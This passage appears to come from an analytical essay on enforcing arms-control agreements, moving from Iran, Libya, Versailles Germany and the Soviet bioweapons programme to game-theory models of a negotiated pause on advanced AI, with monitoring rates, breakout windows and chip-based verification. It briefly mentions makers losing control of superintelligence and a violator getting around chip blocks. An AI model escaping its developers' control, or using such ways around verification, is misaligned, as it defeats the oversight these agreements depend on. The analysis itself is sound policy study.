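Leaders who want nuclear weapons for other reasons can easily cite Libya to justify them. Libya's experience probably made American promises harder to believe, but Iran still accepted one when the sanctions hurt enough and the terms gave it some protection.

### Punishing Iran while it complied

The Obama administration worked to make its promise to Iran believable. It separated the sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme from those over terrorism and missiles, so that Iran could escape the nuclear sanctions without settling the other disputes. It also publicly discouraged Israel from attacking and helped draft a law that limited Congress's role in sanctions relief.

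Donald Trump took office in 2017 after promising to end the deal. His administration at first certified that Iran was complying, and international inspectors were still reporting the same when he withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed the sanctions. In the calculation above, *a* had turned out to be 1. The administration then made twelve demands, many on matters the deal did not cover.

The new sanctions were at least as painful as the old ones. When Iran negotiated the 2015 deal, its oil exports had fallen to just over a million barrels a day. By 2020 they were below half a million. This time, Iran responded by breaking the deal's limits one after another.

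Pauly treats the comparison as close to a natural experiment, in which Iran conceded when it had an assurance and resisted equal or greater pain when it had none. The comparison is useful, but in the second case Washington was also demanding far more, and its partners in the deal opposed the new policy.

Iran had also made concessions before without an assurance that it would be spared. Frightened by the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it stopped much of its work on nuclear weapons. An extreme threat alone was enough to slow the programme, but Iran hid what it had done, kept the staff together and continued research that it could pass off as civilian, which left it the option of starting again.

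When the United States broke its promise in 2018, Iran still had centrifuges and could retaliate by speeding them up. Libya could not have done this, because it had sent its equipment abroad. An agreement that leaves the violator this option is safer for the violator to accept, but the enforcer then has to worry that the violator will restart the programme for other reasons.

### How to make relief believable

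Trading concessions for relief in stages reduces how much the violator has to trust the enforcer. Suppose a programme is worth 6 to the violator and full relief is worth 10, but the violator sees an even chance that the enforcer will keep its word. If it has to give up the whole programme first, it expects relief worth 5 in return for a loss of 6, so it refuses. If the two sides trade in five equal steps and the enforcer breaks its word at the first, the violator can stop there, having lost only 1.2. The staged deal therefore gives it even odds of gaining 4 or losing 1.2, so it accepts.

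The example assumes that a dishonest enforcer would cheat at the first step and that the programme can be divided into five equal parts. In practice, the last hidden site may be worth more than all the others, and the violator will want the most valuable relief in exchange for it.

The kind of relief also matters, because a government can withdraw permission to trade but can't easily recover money that the violator has already spent. In September 2023, Iran released five American detainees, and $6 billion of its frozen oil revenue moved from South Korea to Qatar. Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel before Iran had used any of the money, and Qatar froze it again under American pressure. Holding the money in a third country therefore gave Iran little protection.

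A violator also has more reason to trust a promise of sanctions relief if someone other than the enforcer decides when it has complied. The sanctions on Iraq could end only with the approval of the UN Security Council, so an American veto was enough to keep them. The 2015 deal with Iran avoided this by tying the end of the UN sanctions to a report from the IAEA.

The inspectors need a clear standard for when they are finished. Saddam complained in 1998 that Iraq had met 95 per cent of the demands in three years, and that the other 5 per cent might take ten more. An agreement could specify in advance what evidence would settle each question, including those about weapons a state had destroyed without witnesses. But inspectors can protect a violator only from penalties that depend on their findings. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran even though inspectors were still confirming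 its compliance.

Laws can make sanctions relief harder to reverse, but American sanctions laws have often made relief harder to grant. A 2017 law restricted the president's power to lift some sanctions on Russia. In its last weeks, the first Trump administration tied sanctions on Iran to several disputes so that its successor would struggle to remove them.

Iran's sanctions relief under the 2015 deal depended on the president renewing waivers, so Trump could end it without Congress. If Congress had repealed the sanctions and required a new vote to restore them, leaving the deal would have been harder. Such a law would need an exception for violations that inspectors had confirmed, or it would also weaken the threat of sanctions for cheating. A snapback provision makes penalties quick to restore but does little to reassure a state that complies.

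When the Biden administration tried to revive the nuclear deal in 2021, Iran asked for a written commitment that no future American government would abandon it. A senior American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make". No government can give an absolute guarantee, since a later one can repeal any law, but a violator doesn't need one. If punishment is certain when it refuses to comply, and would hurt it three times as much as losing its programme, it should comply as long as it thinks the chance of being punished anyway is below two-thirds. The United States had abandoned the original deal within three years, and the two governments never restored it.

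## How much depends on who is stronger?

The United States could abandon the 2015 deal partly because Iran was too weak to hold it to its promise. But the United States was also much stronger than North Korea and could not stop it from building a bomb. A state can be stronger than another in some ways without being stronger in all of them.

Military strength determines whether an attack is a realistic threat, and economic dependence matters for sanctions. North Korea was far weaker than the United States, but its artillery near Seoul discouraged an attack, and it had little American trade to lose. A threat to withdraw depends on how each side would fare without the agreement, so a large army doesn't strengthen that threat if the enforcer has no use for the forbidden weapon. Enforcement also depends on resolve, which is how much a government will sacrifice to get its way on a particular issue.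 In the 1980s the United States had leverage over Pakistan but cared more about the war in Afghanistan than about stopping Pakistan's nuclear program.

Military strength can even make an agreement harder to enforce. In Coe and Vaynman's model, S, the gain the two sides share by having a deal, limits what the violator can lose. If the enforcer grows stronger, the violator expects less from a conflict, but the enforcer also offers it less in the deal, so the violator may have no more to lose than before. The weapon also becomes more attractive, because it would cancel out a bigger disadvantage. In the earlier worked example, arming left the violator 10 better off than being punished, and the enforcer had to detect about 11 per cent of failed attempts. If a stronger enforcer makes punishment 2 worse for the violator, and the weapon would still protect the violator as well as before, the gap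 grows to 12 and the enforcer has to detect about 16 per cent.

Strength helps much more if it makes the enforcer willing to fight or join an arms race instead of tolerating the programme.

### The threat of a preventive attack

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro start from the fact that a covert weapons programme threatens nobody until the weapon is finished. The finished weapon shifts the balance of power, so the enforcer has a reason to attack before then.

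A simple calculation shows how this depends on strength. Let N be what the enforcer would lose if the programme succeeded, C the cost of an attack that stops it, and b the chance, as the enforcer sees it, that the programme exists. The enforcer does better to attack if

bN > C

Suppose N is 20. If the suspect is weak and the enforcer would lose only 4 by attacking, it will attack once it thinks a programme is more than 20 per cent likely. If the suspect is strong and the enforcer would lose 16, it needs to be more than 80 per cent sure. If the suspect already has nuclear weapons or a powerful protector, the loss from attacking, C, may be larger than N, and then the enforcer won't attack even with proof of a programme.

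Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, show that if everyone can see military investments, the threat of preventive war deters them without a war. If investments can be hidden, a state may hope to finish the weapon before anyone notices, and its rivals, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. Weak states bear most of the risk. In the example, the enforcer would attack a weak state if the probability that it was building the weapon was a little over 20 per cent, so nearly four in five of the states it attacked on such evidence would be innocent. The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a mistake of this kind, at least as far as the weapons were concerned.

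In another article, *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Debs and Monteiro argue that a state needs both the willingness and the opportunity to acquire nuclear weapons. It is willing if it faces a grave threat and has no ally it can rely on for protection. It has the opportunity if it is strong enough to discourage a preventive attack, or if an ally protects it for long enough to finish. A strong state can therefore meet both conditions without an ally, but a weak state can meet them only if it has a powerful ally whose protection is incomplete. That ally can also threaten to withdraw its protection before the bomb is ready, which helps explain why South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programs.

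The publisher's summary of *Nuclear Politics* says that "weak and unprotected" states cannot get nuclear weapons. Iran, which has no ally willing to fight for it, fits this so far. North Korea fits too, because it had both its artillery and a partial protector in China. But it is hard to judge beforehand how reliable an ally is. Whether or not a protected state builds a bomb, one can always explain its choice afterwards by how much it must have trusted its ally.

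An attack can also make the violator more willing to pursue the technology, even as it reduces the opportunity to do so. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret programme. In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics argues that any coercion has this side effect, because it confirms the violator's fears about how dangerous its surroundings are. She compared policies towards states seeking nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012. Lasting offers of cooperation were the most likely to make a state scale back its programme, and coercive policies carried the greatest risk of speeding it up.

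Governments tend to save coercion for the most stubborn violators, so some of that difference probably reflects their choice of targets rather than the effect of coercion. The study also leaves out states that never started a programme because they feared punishment. Still, the difference is a good reason to doubt that a stronger enforcer can rely on simply threatening more.

### Early deals, late deals and nothing in between

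The balance of power between an enforcer and a violator also changes while the violator's programme is under way. *Give peace a (second) chance* (Bas and Coe, 2018) sets out a theory in which the two sides can make a deal early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the enforcer believes it is close to success, but are unlikely to make one in between.

The reason has to do with the penalties an enforcer would be willing to carry out. In an earlier article, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe found that the enforcer puts off an attack until the weapon seems imminent, because war is expensive and the programme may yet fail. Until then, the worst penalty it can credibly threaten is sanctions. The made-up numbers below show how this could leave a gap in the middle.

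| Stage of the programme | Violator's gain from carrying on | Worst credible penalty | Can a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | Sanctions, which cost it 2 | Yes |
| Middle | 4 | Sanctions, which cost it 2 | No |
| Late | 8 | War, which costs it 10 | Yes |

A late deal must also be more generous, because the violator has more to give up. The prospect of better terms makes an early deal harder to reach. Suppose the enforcer offers terms worth 3 now, and the violator expects terms worth 6 if it gets close to a bomb. Ignoring the cost of the work, the violator should refuse the early offer if it sees a better than even chance of getting that far. The enforcer could promise not to improve its terms later, but the violator has little reason to believe this, since by then the alternative will be war.

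The 1994 agreement with North Korea looks like a late deal, since the country already had the fuel for several bombs and won generous terms under the threat of an attack. Bas and Coe found support for their predictions in the record of nuclear deals, though there have been few such deals.

Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes how a half-built programme that has brought on sanctions and threats can become a bargaining chip, as long as the violator can assure others that it will give up the bomb in return for concessions. A programme can't serve this purpose while it stays secret, so a violator that wants a late deal has to let the enforcer discover how far it has got, and hope that the enforcer offers terms instead of attacking. If the last steps are quick or easy to hide, the enforcer may not learn that the programme is nearly finished until it is too late to do either.

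Strengthening the enforcer can therefore have mixed results. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) summarises Bas and Coe's conclusion, drawn from their 2016 model, that better intelligence, sabotage, missile defence or the means to attack may discourage one would-be proliferator and encourage another.

### Germany after Versailles

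In 1919 the Allies could impose almost any terms on Germany. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and conscription. Allied inspectors had the right to go anywhere in the country at any time. Much of what follows comes from the case study by Koch and colleagues.

The German army began to evade the treaty at once. It abolished its general staff and re-created it as the "Troops Office". A German liaison committee, led by a general who opposed the treaty, delayed inspectors and warned sites that they were coming. The arms maker Krupp designed tanks and called them tractors. German firms developed submarines in the Netherlands and elsewhere, and German pilots and tank crews trained secretly in the Soviet Union.

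The Allies' threats to occupy German territory worked for a while. In the summer of 1920 they gave Germany more time to cut its army but threatened occupation if it missed the new deadline, and Germany met most of their demands. In 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, and a new German government accepted their terms on disarmament and reparations. In 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations. Germany responded by refusing to admit their inspectors for most of the year, so the attempt to enforce payment left the Allies unable to monitor German weapons.

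France and Britain, the main enforcers of the Treaty of Versailles, wanted different things. France had lost a great many lives and feared another invasion. Britain wanted a stable Germany, worried more about communism and French dominance, and came to think the treaty too harsh. After the Ruhr occupation, France felt unable to act without Britain, so British reluctance limited both countries.

The Allies had strong leverage over Germany because they occupied the northern Rhineland, and they had hinted that they would leave in January 1925 if Germany had disarmed satisfactorily. In December 1924 the inspectors reported that it had not. Germany then proposed a security treaty for western Europe, which became the Locarno Pact of October 1925, and the Allies withdrew three months later with the violations unresolved. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government,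 described many of the evasions in parliament. The Allies had long known about nearly all of them, and they disbanded the inspection commissions the next month anyway.

Hitler inherited the foundations of a modern army and expanded it, secretly until 1935 and then openly. Britain and France had proposed a treaty allowing equal forces even before he renounced the limits, and in June 1935 Britain agreed to let Germany build a navy 35 per cent of the size of its own. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, France would act only if Britain joined it, and Britain passed the matter to the League of Nations. According to Koch and colleagues, historians agree that the French or British army could easily have driven the German troops out. The Allies had badly overestimated German strength, which Hitler was by then exaggerating.

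Germany was the weaker side for most of this time, but few threats short of occupation would have hurt it. Its economy was so desperate in the early 1920s that the Allies were easing its reparations and seem never to have seriously considered sanctions. Germany also preferred no deal to the treaty, since it wanted above all for the limits to collapse. The remaining option was force, which the Allies had in abundance but grew steadily less willing to use.

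### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union, unlike Germany, was too strong to attack. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, dates the programme's origins to 1928. A small directorate of the Soviet General Staff ran the military part, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, handled much of the rest.

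In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described what he had worked on. The American and British governments complained to Moscow in private. They also wanted Gorbachev to agree to German reunification and large arms cuts, and they feared that a public scandal would help his hard-line opponents. When American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991, their hosts insisted that the work was defensive.

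Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had broken the convention. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open their non-military biological sites to one another and to work out terms for visiting the military ones. Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* reports that American and British inspectors made secret visits under this "trilateral process". There was evidence that the Soviets had, or were acquiring, fermenters with a total capacity of at least hundreds of thousands of litres. Russian teams visited American and British sites in return. But the governments never agreed on terms for visiting the military laboratories, which were still closed to inspectors when the process petered out in the mid-1990s. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological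 Weapons Program*, Russia later took the official position that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive programme.

An attack on a nuclear superpower was out of the question, and a threat to leave the convention was empty because the United States did not want biological weapons. The enforcers had economic leverage, since Russia badly needed foreign loans and aid in the early 1990s. They made little use of it because they also wanted Russia to secure thousands of nuclear warheads and Yeltsin to stay in power, and cutting off aid would have endangered both.

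A harder line might not have opened the laboratories. According to CISSM, both Gorbachev and Yeltsin failed to end the programme, and the generals who ran it stood to lose their institutes. Germany's civilian government in the 1920s could not control its army either, though some ministers approved of what the army did. A penalty on a whole country puts pressure on its president, but he may be unable to control the people who run the covert programme.

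### Strength or stakes?

Koch and colleagues conclude that differences in stakes and resolve may be the most important influence on whether states comply. In three of their four cases, the violator generally cared much more about its violation than the enforcers cared about stopping it. In the fourth, the radar at Krasnoyarsk, American resolve matched the Soviet Union's and lasted longer.

The Soviet biological weapons case, which the study did not cover, supports the same conclusion. But the reasoning becomes circular if the only evidence that an enforcer cared little is that it gave up. By the study's own account, France cared at least as much about disarmament before Locarno as Germany cared about rearming, yet it could not enforce the treaty because it needed Britain. Enforcement by a coalition depends on the resolve of the least committed member whose help the others need.

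A bigger problem is that their sample contains only violations. Unequal stakes may be just as common in agreements that states kept, in which case they would not explain the violations. Koch and colleagues reply that over more than a century, arms control agreements that nobody violated have been rare. But this counts agreements rather than countries, and only a handful of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's roughly 190 members have run covert weapons programmes in breach of it. A better test would compare those few with members that had similar rivals and technology but complied, and would measure each side's stakes from what governments said and spent before anyone cheated.

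The four cases suggest that a powerful state can force a weaker one to sign terms it hates, which makes cheating more attractive. This point doesn't depend on the sample. The Weimar governments were democratic, but they and most of their public thought the Treaty of Versailles illegitimate. West Germany accepted disarmament after 1945, but that followed a far more complete defeat and a long occupation. Without such a defeat and occupation, an enforcer that uses its strength to get one-sided terms will need more inspectors and heavier penalties afterwards.

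### Is arms control possible only where nobody needs it?

In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that arms control regimes worth having are "achievable only between states who do not need them". The rivalry that makes states want limits on weapons also makes them unwilling to accept or keep those limits. Koch and colleagues suggest that this paradox may explain the failures they studied.

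Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply that states have signed agreements in bad times as well as good. Rivals don't have to trust each other, as long as each believes that the other sees a benefit in the deal. Their main example from a tense period is the INF Treaty of 1987, but relations were already improving by the time Reagan and Gorbachev signed it. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 is a better example. The United States and Britain signed it with the Soviet Union ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, when the two sides were still clearly rivals. It was also easy to keep, because it banned only the tests that other countries could detect from a distance.

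Egel and Vaynman instead attribute the difficulty to the secrets that inspections reveal. This obstacle can shrink while the rivalry continues. In the 1970s, satellites let the superpowers count each other's missiles without sending inspectors, and in the mid-1980s Soviet leaders decided that they needed less secrecy. Cheating does not always end cooperation either. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty while the Krasnoyarsk dispute was unresolved. Other countries did not rush to follow when Syria used chemical weapons or when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

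Bas and Coe's theory contradicts Gray more directly. In their model, two states can make a deal only if they would otherwise end up in a damaging conflict, because a deal benefits them only by avoiding that conflict. Bitter rivals therefore have much to gain from a deal that friendly states would have no use for.

Gray is still partly right. A fierce rivalry raises the value of a deal, but it also raises the value of secretly getting ahead, and may raise it just as much or more. History mostly supports a weaker version of his claim, that rivals have often limited weapons that were easy to count or that neither side badly wanted, but have seldom given up one that might be decisive. Egel and Vaynman suggest widening the range of possible deals by trading limits on different things. For example, the United States might accept limits on its missile defences in return for limits on something that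 worries it more. This could particularly help unequal states, since the weaker one has little reason to accept identical limits that would keep it behind.

### Is the United States losing its leverage?

Most of the successful pressure on nuclear programmes since the 1960s came from the United States. In *The End of Inhibition?*, Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that this pressure depended on American power, agreement between the two parties in Washington, and other countries' acceptance of American leadership. They think all three are eroding.

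| Share of world total | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military and industrial capability, 1989 to 2016 | 15% to 13% | 11% to 23% |
| Economic output adjusted for prices, 1990 to 2021 | 20% to 16% | 3.2% to 19% |

The index of capability in the table weights population and steel heavily, so it overstates China's power. But the other measures that Anderson and colleagues examined also show the United States declining relative to China. This decline matters because a country under American pressure can now turn to another large economy. By 2022 Iran was selling more oil to China than it had in 2017, before the United States reimposed its sanctions.

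American influence over civilian nuclear power has fallen further. Of 33 foreign-built reactors on which construction began after 2000, American companies supplied four, and Chinese and Russian companies supplied 19. When the United States negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement with Vietnam in 2014, it had to settle for a non-binding statement that Vietnam did not intend to enrich uranium, because Russia and Japan were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions.

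Reassuring allies now takes more than it used to. In April 2023 the United States promised South Korea closer consultation on nuclear matters and more visible deployments of American forces. In return, South Korea only reaffirmed its promise not to build nuclear weapons.

Political division makes American promises less reliable, as Iran found when the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018. CNAS (2019) proposed giving Congress the chance to vote down a nuclear deal at the start, so that members who let it pass would be less likely to undermine it later with new sanctions. A president who opposed the deal could still withdraw, so this would help only a little.

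The military part of the argument has held up less well. Anderson and colleagues wrote that Iran's missiles and allied militias had made American threats to attack less credible. They pointed to January 2020, when Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq and Donald Trump chose not to respond with force. The United States then bombed Iran in 2025 and fought a war with it in 2026. It clearly still had the strength and will to attack a state without a powerful protector, as Debs and Monteiro would expect. But the attacks did not settle the dispute over Iran's uranium.

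Resolve may now be the weakest part of American leverage over allies. Dalton (2026) writes that people in the nuclear debate have begun to discuss more seriously whether it would be so bad if some American allies had nuclear weapons, and that some advocates think it would serve American interests. Dalton calls the hope that allied nuclear weapons would solve the problems of America's alliances "strategic wishful thinking". This discussion weakens the threat to withdraw protection, even if it remains only talk. An ally considering a covert programme in the 1970s had to reckon with losing American protection, but one that already doubts this protection has less to lose and may also suspect that Washington would come to accept the bomb.

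## When would a threat to resume AI development deter a secret AI programme?

In an agreement to pause advanced AI, each party can threaten to resume development if another cheats. A government that resumed would probably have a use for the AI it could then build, unlike the United States with biological weapons. But the parties would have agreed to pause because they thought a race was dangerous, so a violator may doubt that anyone would restart one.

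In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out when a violator should believe a threat to resume development. In the model, a leading country and a follower agree to stop making their AI systems more capable but continue safety research. Each then decides whether to keep its promise or advance in secret. A country that discovers the other's cheating in time can restart its own programme or keep waiting.

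| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It advances in secret and the other does not respond in time (a breakout) | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better to advance whatever the other does, so they race and get 1.0 each. Monitoring can change this, because a violator whose rival finds out in time gets a race instead of a breakout. If τ is the chance of that, a country complies if

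2.5 ≥ 1.0τ + 3.2(1 − τ)

which means that τ must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

A country that cheated anyway would still have a 68 per cent chance of success. To cut that to 10 per cent, the two countries would need about six times as much monitoring, which at Gan's prices would cost each of them more than the agreement is worth. If the violator thinks there is only an even chance that detection will lead to a restart, the probability of detection needed to deter it, τ, rises from 32 to 64 per cent.

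### Would the other country really restart?

By the time a country discovers the cheating, it has already paid for the monitoring, so it only has to compare racing with waiting. Restarting is better if

(1 − p₂)χZ > c − d + (p₂ − p₁)Y

| Symbol | Meaning | Gan's value |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | Chance of catastrophe if one country advances | 0.2 |
| p₂ | Chance of catastrophe if both advance | 0.4 |
| Z | Value of strategic control, meaning dominance through AI | 4 |
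| χ | Share of that control the country expects from a race | 0.5 |
| Y | Value of surviving, apart from control | 1 |
| c | Cost of developing AI | 0.8 |
| d | Cost of staying paused | 0.2 |

The left side is the share of control that the country recovers by racing, multiplied by the chance that it survives, which comes to 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the extra risk to everything else the country values, which comes to 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The left side is larger, so the country would gain by restarting and its threat is credible.

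The result depends heavily on p₂. The next table shows the results of Gan's formulas for other values of p₂, with everything else unchanged. This calculation is not in Gan's paper.

| Chance of catastrophe in a race (p₂) | Payoff from racing | Better than waiting (0.6)? | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | Yes | 44% |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | Yes | 37% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | Yes | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes | 28% |
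| 0.6 | 0.4 | No | No level is enough |

Greater danger helps the agreement at first, because a more dangerous race is a worse punishment. But once the danger rises above about 0.53, the country that discovers the cheating would rather wait than race, so the violator can expect a breakout even if the other country detects its programme on the first day.

Whether the threat deters depends on how much the violator thinks the enforcer fears a race. A government that argues for a pause by warning that a race would probably end in disaster also gives others a reason to think it would not join one. It might do better to threaten a limited restart, or sanctions, which carry no such risk. Gan's model leaves out both options.

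A country that is far ahead may be especially reluctant to restart. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a different model to find how bad each country must think a catastrophe would be before it prefers to pause. This threshold depends on whether its rival is pausing too. In one possible outcome, which they call "subversion", the leader stays paused because it fears a catastrophe and may well win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

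Their formulas show how easily this could happen. Suppose the winner takes everything, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the leader would win nine times in ten if both countries did the same thing. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they illustrate, the leader stays paused against a racing laggard if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least about as bad as winning would be good. The laggard gives up racing against a paused leader only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least about 3.7 times as bad as winning would be good. If both think it would be twice as bad, the leader stays paused and the laggard races.

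### Why the response window shrinks

Even a credible threat works only if the leader can act on it before the follower catches up. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. It takes longer because about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas and methods that spread from the leader, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes. The leader's response window at the start of the pause is therefore 12 months.

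The window then shrinks, although neither country's AI improves, because both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's research capacity doubles every year. A covert programme that starts later in the pause has the same gap to close but more chips, so after two years the follower needs only 5.74 months to close it.

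A shorter response window requires more intensive monitoring. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a covert programme, and w the length of the window in months. The chance of exposure within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). To keep that chance at 32 per cent, mw has to be about 0.383, so m has to double if the window halves.

Monitoring at a rate of m exposures a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Each country's payoff from pausing is only 1.5 higher than from racing, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 exposures a month. At that rate, the window has to be at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months.

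| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring cost to each country | Payoff from pausing, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the catch-up time is below 6.89 months, and each country would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than keep paying for enough monitoring. They could still deter cheating at month 24, but the monitoring would cost them more than the agreement is worth. By comparison, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario Gan uses, has proposed a five-year pause.

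Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. No evidence guided the values of survival and control, and the lag and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's own judgements. The date moves a long way when they change:

- If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. If it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start.
- If the leader needs two months to get its programme running again, the agreement fails after month 10.9.
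- If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, it also fails after month 10.9.
- If the follower also has to match the leader's safety research, the pause becomes safer and therefore worth more to both, and it can last until month 25.5.

The date also depends on how dangerous a race would be. Gan's formulas imply that the agreement would fail after about month 6 if p₂ were 0.3 and after about month 28 if it were 0.5. Gan also tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would initially be unwilling to resume development at that risk, so nothing deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers this risk, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement then works only until month 10.4, when the window becomes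 too short.

It is also unclear how much the follower would gain by catching up. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader after a year. But the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The breakout is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it against the leader before the pause ends. If only finishing first matters, this follower has much less reason to cheat.

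The idea that the window shrinks is better supported than any of the dates, but it too depends on an assumption, that the countries keep adding chips. If the agreement also froze the supply of computing power, and inspectors could verify the freeze, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling.

*AI Breakout Time*, an essay written shortly before a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, proposes designing the whole agreement around this interval. Just as the 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb, the agreement would limit AI so that a violator needed at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. If a better algorithm leaked and shortened that time, the authority overseeing the pause could order countries to delete their most advanced models or hold fewer chips. The margin is long because a violator expected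 to need three years might need only one.

This deals with the shrinking window directly, and in principle it is a better rule than a fixed limit on capability. But each time the limit tightened, governments and companies would have to give up models or chips they had been allowed to keep. A refusal could be the start of a covert programme or an honest disagreement about the estimate, and the other parties would have to decide which.

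### Rivals that are nearly equal

Gan's main example has a weak follower, whose own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's speed at the same level of capability. The rest of its progress comes from learning from the leader. A stronger follower can close the same six-month gap much faster, because its own research, unlike learning from the leader, doesn't slow down as the gap narrows.

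If the follower matches the leader's computing power but learns nothing from the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the two countries will pay for, so the agreement never starts. If monitoring cost half as much, a catch-up time of 3.45 months would be long enough for the agreement to start. Gan's formula for the catch-up time implies that the agreement would then last about five months.

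If the two are also equal in capability, a violator pulls ahead as soon as it begins. The threat to restart can then work only if winning takes more than a small lead. The agreement can last until month 12.4 if a breakout becomes decisive only after the equivalent of 12 months' progress at full speed, but the agreement can't start if six months' progress is enough.

The United States and China may be closer to the main example than to these cases. Finke cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, which is close to Gan's six-month lag. According to *AI Breakout Time*, Chinese companies also depend heavily on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. That supports Gan's assumption that much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. But if China gained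 better access to chips, the response window could become much shorter even if its models stayed just as far behind.

### Would anyone want to cheat?

Gan assumes that a country always gains from an unanswered breakout. Two other analyses suggest that if AI is dangerous enough, a country may not want one.

The first comes from Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their report on security features for AI chips. They propose that each chip contain a processor that can prove what the chip is doing or block prohibited uses. To see whether an agreement built on such chips would last, they give cooperation a value of 1, and both losing a race and suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. Let U be the value of winning safely, P the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and v the chance that the first country to cheat wins the race. Nobody gains by cheating if

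U(1 − P)v < 1

If U is 1.5 and P is 0.1, the agreement holds as long as v is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would keep v closer to 0.5, because the other country would soon start racing too.

In this model, greater danger always makes the agreement more stable. If U is 1.5 and P is above one third, a country would not cheat even if it were certain to win. (The report gives the threshold as 1/U, which would be two thirds, but its own inequality implies 1 − 1/U.)

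In Aarne and Petrie's model, the threat to restart stays credible however dangerous AI is, because a country that stays behind gets 0, the same as in a catastrophe, and so loses nothing by racing. In Gan's model, a country that waits gets 0.6, so a sufficiently frightened country lets the violator go ahead. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably prefer defeat by other people to destruction by AI, which would make cheating somewhat more tempting. That preference would also make the threat to restart less credible, because waiting would no longer be as bad as a catastrophe.

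The design of the chips also affects the threat. If the chips only report how they are being used, the other country can respond to cheating at once by putting its own chips to prohibited uses. If the chips block those uses, cheating is harder, but the block can also delay the other country's restart. A violator that finds a way around the block may then gain a large advantage while its rival's chips are still blocked.

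Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that an agreement not to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would need little enforcement. They argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as people who want to race usually claim, then rivals might go to war to stop it, its makers might lose control of it, and whoever did control it could overturn their own country's democracy. Each country would therefore rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma.

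In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one builds superintelligence, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will. This is why they think even quite imperfect verification would be enough. But if building it alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the country would need to see at least an even chance that the other will hold back. If it were worth 11, the country would build regardless of what it expected the other to do, and the agreement would need a threat to enforce it.

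They also suggest that "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough". That leaves a threat of force in place, although no treaty would have to state it.

### What the disagreement turns on

One source of disagreement is how dangerous AI would be for a country that builds it alone. In Gan's example, p₁ is half of p₂, perhaps because a country without a rival close behind can be more careful. If p₁ rose above 0.34 and nothing else changed, a breakout would be worth less than the pause, so no country would have a reason to cheat.

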